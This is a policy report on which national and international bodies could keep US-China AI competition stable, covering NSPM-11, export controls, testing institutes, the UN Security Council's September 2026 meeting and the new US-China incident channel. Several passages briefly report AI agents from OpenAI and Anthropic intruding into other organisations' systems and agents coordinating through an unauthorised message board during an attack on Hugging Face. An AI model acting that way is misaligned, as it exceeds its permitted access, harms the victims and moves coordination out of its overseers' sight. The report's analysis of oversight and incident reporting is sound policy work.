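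The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allows weapons that select and attack targets on their own, though many need approval from senior officials. NSPM-11 ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. In November Trump and Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The directive is an obvious place for the United States to carry out its side of that agreement, but it applies only to American forces, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without China's consent.

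The 18 US intelligence agencies do more than anyone else in Washington to assess who has which capabilities. NSPM-11 orders the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, including how other governments plan to use and regulate it. Such information would be essential for verifying an agreement. But the stated purpose is to find threats to American security and competitiveness, so an analyst could fully comply without ever studying whether American progress was frightening China into a dangerous response.

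DiMolfetta (2026), in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*, reported in June that the acting director of national intelligence had removed roughly 50 staff in less than a week. The cuts reached a unit that coordinates the agencies' work, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*. Clayton has since taken over the office, which is trying to do more on AI after losing some of the staff who did this coordination.

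NSPM-11 also asks the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing companies protect their models from theft and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). This makes sense from an American official's point of view, but it worsens the dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, because a rival that cannot steal a technology has more reason to attack it.

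A smaller weakness of NSPM-11 is that it defines "AI incident response" too narrowly for some crises. The term covers dealing with AI systems that lose data or stop working properly, whether through malfunction or attack. It probably wouldn't cover an American agent that worked properly but broke into a Chinese network. The public text also never uses the term again, so it doesn't make any agency responsible even for the incidents it defines.

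### Commerce and the Treasury

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule also covers chips made abroad with American technology, so the United States can require a licence for a chip made in a Taiwanese plant.

Export licensing is one of the few American powers that can directly change how quickly a rival develops AI. The law's aims include to keep exports from adding significantly to another country's military strength in ways that harm American security, to advance foreign policy and to preserve American technological leadership. Stability is not a separate aim, and it is hard to tell how concern for it should affect a licence decision. Selling more chips to China might ease Chinese fears of falling behind,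 but the same chips could help China's army. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review licence applications, so any of them could raise the effect on stability.

The Commerce Department also houses the government's main centre for testing AI models, previously called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It exists by decision of the commerce secretary and has no power to demand access to a model. In 2025 the department asked it to compare American and foreign AI systems and judge the state of international competition. That task is close to the neutral assessment that a body responsible for stability would need. In September 2025 the centre published a study of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

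The centre is poorly placed to continue that work. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April the department fired a new director within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that the head of the centre's parent institute became acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press, which supplied the ABC article, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters hope this will bring money and attention. Reporting to the White House would also make the centre's findings less convincing to foreign governments, which already have reason to suspect that an American agency's comparisons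 will favour American models.

According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US Treasury restricts American investment in some Chinese AI companies and helps lead AI talks with Beijing. The paper quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

### China

China divides the work similarly but publishes much less about it. The foreign ministry promotes China's proposals for global AI governance and represents the country in arms control talks. The commerce ministry enforces the Export Control Law of 2020, which allows China to retaliate against countries that abuse their own export controls. The ministry has restricted exports of rare earths and other materials that chip and weapons makers need, so it can put pressure on the United States much as American chip rules do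 on China.

China's cyberspace regulator has more direct power over AI companies than any American agency. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rules mainly govern what Chinese users see and do not cover research or systems that a company keeps from the public, so a laboratory could train a very powerful model for its own use without triggering them.

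The Chinese Communist Party's commissions outrank the ministries. Xi chairs the Central National Security Commission, which coordinates security policy, and the commission that oversees the cyberspace regulator. Another commission, created in 2023, directs science and technology policy. Xi also chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and wants them to use AI widely. He can therefore settle disagreements between the foreign ministry and the army. Outsiders rarely learn whether anyone argued for restraint, or whether an official would feel safe doing so.

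### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, studies serious dangers from advanced models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also tests models that companies agree to share. It has no legal power to demand a model or to stop a release. Its budget is roughly eight times that of its American counterpart, CAISI, so it may well know more about how current models behave. That could make it a useful source of evidence. But relations between the United States and China are outside its remit, and Britain does not control either country's laboratories.

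The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models sold in the EU. It can demand documents from their developers, test the models and restrict their sale. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also apply to American companies that want European customers.

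The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the EU's treaties, national security remains each member state's responsibility. If a company sells the same model to hospitals and to an army, the AI Office can still examine what the company does to make the model safe, but it cannot regulate a version that only the army uses. A European regulator might therefore know a great deal about a model's dangerous abilities but have no authority over the uses most likely to alarm another state.

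### Can the offices that compete also restrain?

The officials who know most about AI and national power usually have orders to win the competition. Clayton's agencies would have to check whether China was keeping an agreement, but Clayton also leads the effort to keep America ahead. Commerce decides how many chips China can buy, and it has a legal mandate to preserve American leadership. The pressure to compete may grow. The *Memorandum for President Trump on the Intelligence Community*, from the US think tank SCSP, recommends that the intelligence agencies do more to slow adversaries' progress in AI.

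NSPM-11 promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". The memorandum doesn't define the phrase, which may mean only better tools for American soldiers, but a Chinese planner who has read Aschenbrenner on "complete dominance" could reasonably take it as a warning. If the officials carrying out the memorandum later assured Beijing that the lead would never threaten China's nuclear deterrent, they would have to reconcile that assurance with their own instructions.

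The United States has dealt with a similar conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress concluded that one body should not do both, and in 1974 it gave the safety work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

But a separate, independent office for restraint could lack information and influence. Competing organisations can also restrain themselves when they share a danger, as the American and Soviet navies did under the Incidents at Sea agreement. An arrangement between American and Chinese cyber forces to report runaway AI agents might work for the same reason. The Pentagon seems less likely to give up a lead voluntarily.

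Defenders of the present system can reply that the National Security Council exists to weigh such aims against each other. In their view, departments should argue for their own missions, and the president should hear them all and choose. The council's rules support this by requiring its staff to consider a full range of views and assess the risks of each option, and by letting them develop options that no department has proposed. A president could make stability a priority immediately, without a new law.

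This reply is right about authority but less convincing about practice. A smaller staff has less time to develop options that no department wants. Intelligence chiefs have orders to report on foreign AI threats and the Pentagon has orders to adopt AI quickly, so the council will receive papers on both anyway. It will probably receive a paper on reassuring China only if someone there asks for one. Even a well-run council serves one country, and might decide after careful thought that a large lead was worth the risk of alarming China. Xi's commissions could likewise decide that a large lead was worth the risk of alarming the United States.

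### What companies decide by default

Governments have left many decisions that affect stability to the companies that build frontier AI. A company usually decides when to train a stronger model, how long to test it, which countries' customers may use it and whether to publish its weights. It also decides how hard to look for incidents and, where the law sets no deadline, when to tell the victims. Australia learned of the OpenAI agent's breach only when the company reported it.

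The US government has largely accepted this. According to ABC News, Trump asked leading AI companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not explained how it will check compliance. Amodei has since proposed a law that would take some of these decisions away from companies.

The government depends on the companies as well. Nguyen points out in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the national security agencies run on computing facilities and models that they did not build and do not own. Nguyen was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. To limit this dependence, NSPM-11 requires agencies to make sure, by contract or other means, that no company can switch off or secretly alter an AI system the armed forces rely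 on. The requirement reduces companies' influence over military use but leaves them in charge of most decisions about development and release.

Companies are poorly placed to manage relations between states. No government has authorised them to make promises on its behalf, and their directors answer mainly to shareholders. A company that delayed a model to reassure the Chinese government would lose sales to competitors and might be acting against its own government's policy.

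AI companies and governments each have only part of the information needed to judge whether a new model threatens stability. Anthropic or OpenAI may know more than any government about what its newest model can do. But if that model turned out to be unusually good at finding ships in satellite images, any danger to China's submarines would depend on where they patrol, how well they hide and what other sensors the US Navy has. Navies keep those facts secret, and a company would normally have no right to see them. The government may not learn of the model's ability until the company announces it.

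### How the main bodies compare

The table applies the five questions to the bodies that matter most. The mandate entries are based only on published documents, so they would not reflect any secret instructions.

| Body | Written mandate for stability during AI development? | Decisive states inside? | Information | Power to act | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Council | No, but it can consider any security question | US only | Broad, including secret intelligence | Advises the president, who can give orders | Days, if the president is interested |
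| US State Department | No, but it has a general role in arms control | US only | Depends on other agencies | Can negotiate on the president's instructions | Fast for messages, slow for agreements |
| Pentagon | No; deterrence and military advantage | US only | Strong on military uses | Controls its own forces and purchases | Fast in a crisis |
| US intelligence agencies | No; finding foreign threats | US only | Strong on rivals, weaker on company laboratories | Mainly inform others | Days or less |
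| Commerce export controls | No; security, foreign policy and technological lead | US only | Licence applications and intelligence | Can block chip sales | Often months |
| CAISSI | No; testing and comparing models | US only | What companies choose to share | Cannot compel | Before a release, if companies cooperate |
| Chinese party commissions | None published | China only | Probably broad | Can direct ministries and companies | Unclear to outsiders |
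| UK AI Security Institute | No; dangers from advanced models | Neither | What companies choose to share | Cannot compel | Before a release, if companies cooperate |
| EU AI Office | No; military and security uses excluded | Neither | Can demand documents on models sold in the EU | Can restrict sales; the Commission can impose fines | Probably months |
| Frontier AI companies | No | Neither government | Best on their own models, poor on rival states | Can delay or withdraw their own models | Hours or days |

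## Which international bodies hold part of the job today?

The UN Security Council comes closest to holding the whole job. The UN Charter gives it the main responsibility for international peace, and the United States, China and Russia are permanent members. But each of them can veto any action, and the Council has so far discussed frontier AI without making binding rules. Other international bodies study AI, test models or agree voluntary standards, but most of them leave out either China or military questions.

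### What the UN Charter asks of the Security Council

The UN Security Council has fifteen members. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France sit permanently. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Five articles of the UN Charter largely determine what the Council could do about AI.

Article 24 of the UN Charter gives the Security Council "primary responsibility for the maintenance of international peace and security", a broader mandate than any other international body has. The Charter does not limit this responsibility to particular weapons or causes of war, so it would cover a crisis over AI as much as a border dispute. UN members agree under Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions.

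Article 26 of the UN Charter makes the Security Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments, with help from a committee of the permanent members' military chiefs. The Council set up a commission on conventional weapons in 1947, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree, and the Council has never sent UN members such a plan. The article would also be hard to apply to AI, because the same data centre might be used to design medicines and to search for submarines, so it is not clearly an armament.

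Under Article 27, the Council's procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting, need nine votes from any members. Other decisions also need nine votes, but any permanent member can veto them by voting against. If fourteen members voted for a resolution obliging every state to report serious AI incidents within two days, it would fail if the United States voted against it but pass if the United States abstained. A country involved in a dispute is supposed to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but that rule doesn't cover sanctions or other binding measures.

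The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force only after it finds, under Article 39, a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It has interpreted "threat to the peace" broadly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, its resolution 1373 required all states to stop the financing of terrorism. In 2004, resolution 1540 required them to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups.

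The Council could use the same method to require every state to prevent terrorists from using AI to build biological weapons. It was able to agree on the earlier resolutions because they did not target a permanent member, but the United States could veto a finding that its own progress in AI threatened the peace.

It is also unclear how Article 39 applies to AI, according to *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The report adds that the Council has no regular access to technical experts on AI and that existing UN mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for an AI-enabled attack. If unidentified AI agents shut down a country's power grid, Council members would have to argue about the law and the evidence during the crisis.

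### The Council's meeting of September 2026

Britain organised the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States organised the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Members were still discussing the Council's role in September 2025, when South Korea held a debate. The topics the United Nations listed for the debate included how the Council, which has the Charter mandate for peace, might help use AI's benefits and reduce its risks.

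On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the risk that humans lose control of it. France, which held the Council's rotating presidency that month, called the meeting. Calling it was a procedural matter, so the United States could not have vetoed it.

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting and later explained why France had called it in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). He pointed to that summer's intrusions by OpenAI and Anthropic models, which happened even though both companies had promised to secure their models better. He thought it naive to assume that governments knew about every such incident.

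According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France also argued on legal grounds that AI falls within the Council's purview because it makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in cyber operations, biology and chemistry. This is a good argument for something like resolution 1540, but it is much less useful for deciding what the Council should do if one permanent member gets so far ahead that the others feel threatened.

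The Council then heard from four experts and executives. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting them and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for licensing of frontier AI.

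Bengio rejected the companies' claim that they cannot slow down because they are racing one another. "The race is not a law of nature," he told the Council. That is a fair reply to an American company whose main competitors are a few miles away and subject to the same laws, but a less complete reply to governments. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a state can choose restraint, but this is sensible only if it has some reason to think its rival will do the same.

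OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common ways to measure capabilities and assess risks, quick reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to share warnings. He told UN members that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

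Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for dangerous models, a notification system for incidents that affect global security, and ways for states to assess frontier AI and verify one another's commitments.

The fourth speaker, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, called for companies to share complete records of what their AI agents do. He thought the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, including between "a few countries and the rest of the world". He proposed more open-source AI, which would also help his company, since it hosts such models. Open-source AI might reassure small countries, but it would do little to narrow the gap created when a company keeps a more powerful model private.

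Amodei's request for verification would probably do the most for stability between states, because they have little reason to rely on a promise of restraint that nobody can check. Most of the other requests were about safe models and fast warnings. According to the published accounts, no speaker asked the Council to manage the balance of power between the United States and China.

### What the major powers told the Council

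The Center on International Cooperation reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told members that international talks on AI must not "drift toward global governance". Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reports that he rejected any attempt to build a "globalist" system to control super intelligence, the administration's term for AI in general. He saw no reason to pause development and thought countries should improve their own ability to understand, use and regulate the technology.

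Kratsios had given the Council a similar message a year earlier, before the summer's incidents. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that President Trump had also rejected any international scheme to govern AI the day before the 2026 meeting. In the same week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Xi's position. The United States still accepts some cooperation, such as the incident channel it agreed to with China that month. It objects mainly to rules that a large international body would make or enforce.

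China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of his speech, he called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. On military AI, he asked states to avoid miscalculation and arms races and to ensure that humans always make the final decision. He also criticised exclusive technology groups that force countries to choose sides, an apparent reference to American policy. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

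Russia was closer to Washington on international oversight. Its deputy ambassador agreed that humans must control AI but wanted each state to decide on its own controls and any international dialogue to proceed by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language summary of the meeting. Russia might therefore veto international inspectors even if a future American president supported them.

The United States led in nuclear technology in 1946 and proposed a world authority to control it, which the Soviet Union refused. In 2026 the United States has the best AI but rejects global control, while China, its closest competitor, supports UN oversight. National interest explains much of this, because international rules might slow the leader or give others access to its technology. China also takes little risk by supporting UN oversight while the United States can be expected to block it, so Beijing's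 speeches are weak evidence that it would admit inspectors to its own laboratories.

The meeting was a briefing, and accounts from Xinhua, Reuters and the Center on International Cooperation describe no resolution or other decision. Barrot called it the first step in an international effort to regulate AI, which he said would take time but was irreversible. That effort has continued mainly outside the Council. In November about 50 participants, including heads of government, researchers and leaders of AI companies, joined talks that President Emmanuel Macron held in Paris and online. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities, Warns of ‘Real Risks’* lists their priorities as independent public assessment of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers.

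The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the declaration from those talks, commits participants to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It also recognises that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. This is a sensible view of AI safety, but it leaves open which body should act when the others don't.

The Council discussed technology again on 24 November in a debate about resolving conflicts. Fu told members that AI and unmanned systems could help keep the peace or could drive escalation, according to People's Daily's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

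### What the Council could still do

The Center on International Cooperation thinks the permanent members of the UN Security Council are too divided to create a new Council body for AI. It recommends that the Council use its existing tools better by holding regular briefings on AI, paying more attention to AI in its work on particular countries, and explaining more clearly when an AI-related danger would count as a threat to the peace. These steps would require few resources and would give members some practice before a crisis.

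The UN Security Council can meet at very short notice. Even if no member government asks for a meeting, the secretary-general can use Article 99 of the UN Charter to bring a danger to the Council's attention. In September, Secretary-General António Guterres, whose term ends in December 2026, named runaway AI as one of three existential threats.

A public meeting of the UN Security Council can be useful even if a veto prevents action. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, showed the Council photographs of Soviet missile sites. The UN secretary-general, U Thant, sent proposals to Kennedy and Khrushchev, though they settled the crisis directly with each other. Evidence of an AI attack would be less persuasive than those photographs, because the accused government could dismiss server logs as forgeries and few diplomats could judge whether it was right.

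The Security Council has found it easier to agree on terrorism, but technology has complicated that work too. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Council members planned their first joint statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks that included new language on technology. All five permanent members face a similar threat from terrorism, and they would find it much harder to settle a dispute over who may build the most powerful AI.

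### The UN's scientific panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly passed resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. It must publish a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it, and it can issue shorter briefs. The General Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

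The panel can respond to events faster than a yearly report would allow. In September 2026, about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, it published a brief on the incident, including the agents' use of an unauthorised message board to coordinate, and warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". A government without its own AI specialists could use such a brief to understand an incident instead of relying only on the developer or a rival state.

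The resolution limits both the panel and the dialogue to non-military matters. The attack on Hugging Face was within that limit because one company's agents attacked another company. If the same agents had belonged to the Pentagon, or had broken into a Chinese naval network, the panel would have had much weaker grounds for addressing the attack. The panel can report that models are getting better at analysing satellite images, but it has no mandate to work out whether they could find Russian missile launchers.

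There was a reasonable case for this limit. Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that UN work on civilian AI is more likely to succeed because the permanent members disagree so strongly about security. By starting with civilian work, the UN could build expertise and a reputation that would help with harder subjects later. This approach may well have made the panel possible. The drawback is that scientists could spend several years earning governments' trust, and the balance of power could shift in that time.

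The Global Dialogue brings governments, companies and researchers together to share experience and discuss how to govern AI. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, describes it as part of a broad UN effort to assess AI and consider possible curbs on its use. The dialogue was launched in New York in September 2025, and the resolution scheduled meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its chairs summarise the discussion, but the dialogue cannot make rules. The United States and China could use the meetings to explain their policies to the whole world, but because the dialogue meets only once a year, a warning about an escaped AI agent would have to be sent through another channel.

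### Summits and testing institutes

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading companies promised to say which risks they would consider intolerable and not to release models that posed them. Later summits focused more on economic benefits. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. A year later, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at the New Delhi summit. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

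The summits have no permanent staff and no way to enforce promises. Voluntary commitments may also guarantee little. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Seoul commitments, but their agents still entered other organisations' systems in summer 2026. However, the commitments were mainly about assessing severe risks before release, and several of the intrusions happened during tests.

Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. It reviews what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work, but it makes no policy recommendations. The report overlaps considerably with the UN panel's work, and Bengio's role in both should at least help them avoid accidental contradictions.

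National testing bodies formed a network in November 2024. Its founding members were the United States, Britain, the EU, France, Japan, Canada, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Members compare methods and run joint tests, including tests of AI agents.

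Such work would be essential to any agreement that limited what models can do. If an American and a British institute get different results from the same model, inspectors could hardly use the test to accuse China of cheating. Chinese institutions would need to trust the tests too, but China was not a founding member of the network. The network also depends on its national members, and several of them, including the American centre, cannot force a company to hand over a model.

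### The G7, the OECD and NATO

The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies, including the United States. In 2023 it started the Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and organised an AI meeting at Evian. The Paris Call lists that meeting among the foundations for its work.

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, publishes companies' reports on how they follow the G7 code. It also maintains a database of AI incidents and has proposed a common format for reporting them. It first adopted its principles for trustworthy AI in 2019. The G20, which includes countries outside the OECD such as China and Russia, endorsed principles based on them the same year.

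The OECD is therefore better than the G7 at producing standards that a rival might accept. But China belongs to neither, and neither has a mandate to prevent war. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese hospital's network, an OECD record of the incident might help researchers later, but Beijing would want an explanation from Washington immediately.

NATO has a security mandate. It adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024, with principles that cover lawfulness, human responsibility and reliability. Its members can consult one another whenever one of them feels threatened, and they have long experience of sharing intelligence. NATO contributes to stability by deterring attacks on its members, and common rules could prevent accidents among allied forces. But its purpose is to defend one side. Adopting AI faster might make its members safer but also alarm Russia, which is not a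 member and so cannot object within NATO.

### Meetings on military AI

Until recently, diplomacy on military AI was mostly about autonomous weapons. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies conflict and arms control, says the focus has broadened since 2023 to other military uses, such as planning and intelligence. Much of this broader discussion takes place at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

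The first summit met in The Hague in February 2023, and both the United States and China supported its call for responsible military use of AI. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed document, but China did not. Of the 85 countries at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 endorsed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. The trend is discouraging, although a government may refuse a declaration for reasons that have little to do with how carefully its military uses AI.

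Every UN member can take part in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security. The committee has approved resolutions on military AI since 2024, and the Assembly now holds regular discussions on the subject. The committee has also considered the dangers of putting AI into nuclear command systems, a topic closer to strategic stability than any the scientific panel is allowed to address.

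The committee's resolutions are not binding, and the major military powers have struggled to agree even on narrower questions. Nabil recalls that the committee's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, only stressed the need to address the problem, yet India and Russia voted against it and China abstained. The committee can show what most countries want, but a lead in civilian AI research, which might matter more than any weapon now in service, still falls largely outside its discussions.

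### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. In September 2026, Fu told the Security Council that the organisation had been set up in Shanghai, called it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, and invited more countries to join.

Its supporters emphasise access to AI for developing countries, shared standards and coordinated national policies. These aims fit Fu's view that AI should not become a game for rich countries. They could also lead more countries to use Chinese models and follow Chinese standards, much as American export policy promotes American technology.

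Beijing presents the organisation as a contribution to the UN's work on governing AI, and Fu told China Daily (2026) that China would work through the UN on major questions. But Washington already rejects global governance of AI at the UN, so it is unlikely to accept an organisation based in Shanghai. Without the United States, the organisation could help its members use AI and might even agree safety rules for Chinese models, but it could not reassure Beijing about what American companies were building.

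### How the international bodies compare

The table applies the five questions to each body, counting the United States, China and Russia as the decisive states.

| Body | Written mandate for stability during AI development? | Decisive states inside? | Information | Power to act | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | General mandate for peace, with no specific task on AI | All three, each with a veto | Members and invited experts | Can bind states and impose sanctions if no permanent member objects | Can meet within hours; a veto can stop action |
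| UN scientific panel | No; non-military science | Experts serve as individuals | Mainly published evidence | Reports only | Yearly report and shorter briefs |
| Global Dialogue | No; non-military discussion | Open to all three | What participants share | None | Yearly |
| AI summits | No; safety and economic benefits | US and China | International AI Safety Report | Voluntary promises | Roughly yearly |
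| Institute network | No; testing methods | US only | Members' tests | Cannot compel | Probably months |
| G7 and OECD | No; economic policy and voluntary standards | US only | Company reports and public records of incidents | Mostly voluntary | Usually months |
| NATO | No; defence of its members | US only | Shared intelligence | Members' armed forces | Fast in a crisis |
| REAIM | No; responsible military use | US and China have taken part | What governments disclose | Voluntary declarations | Every year or two |
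| First Committee | No; disarmament and security in general | All three | What governments submit | Non-binding resolutions | Yearly |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No; cooperation and access to AI | China; US membership unlikely | Depends on members | Little sign of any power to compel | Too new to judge |

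## How much of the gap do the US-China AI talks fill?

The talks fill a small but useful part of the gap. They bring together the two states that lead in frontier AI, and both have promised to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. But the governments have published no rules for those warnings, the talks don't limit what either side may build, and Russia doesn't take part. The dialogue's stated subject, AI's risks and benefits, could include the balance of power between the two countries, but neither government's announcement mentions that balance.

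### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two governments did not hold a second round before President Joe Biden left office.

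A narrower effort got further when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) describes this as their first substantive joint statement on AI's dangers to national security. The agreement was hard to reach because Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk and Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere. The statement still left each side free to use AI for early warning or for recommending a strike.

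AI returned to the agenda through trade talks on 20 September 2026, when the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in a single sentence after its account of the trade talks. China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the Americans used the meeting to propose an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

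Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. Xi said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" in AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. That night the White House announced the AI dialogue and the incident channel in a fact sheet. China published its own list of eight outcomes the next day, with AI seventh.

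The wording comes from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) and from the American paragraph quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026):

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
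| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry's English text kept "AI". This makes little difference as long as Washington uses the new term for AI in general. It could matter if an official later read the term in its older, narrower sense, which would exclude an ordinary agent that breaks into a hospital's network.

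Bessent described an agenda for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. China's public summary of the dialogue had included neither topic. Bessent also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

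Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. Lawder and Chiacu quote him describing the agreement in two different ways: that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should start without a human.

These would be very different commitments. A warship's defensive guns may have only seconds to hit an incoming missile, so some fire automatically, and the broader version could restrict them. Under the narrower version, a commander could approve an invasion and then let drones choose their own targets. Either version would go further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent's interview is weak evidence of what Xi accepted, and Bessent didn't explain how either side would verify the other's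 compliance.

Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade will probably take up much of their time. They still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens to their tariff truce, which they extended by only two months in September. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan, so any progress on AI in Miami is more likely to come from the two leaders' meeting.

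### What the governments have said about the incident channel

The day after the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public documents still didn't specify who would staff the channel, what should trigger a warning or what should follow one. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as one the governments were still setting up. There is therefore no public record to show whether the channel works.

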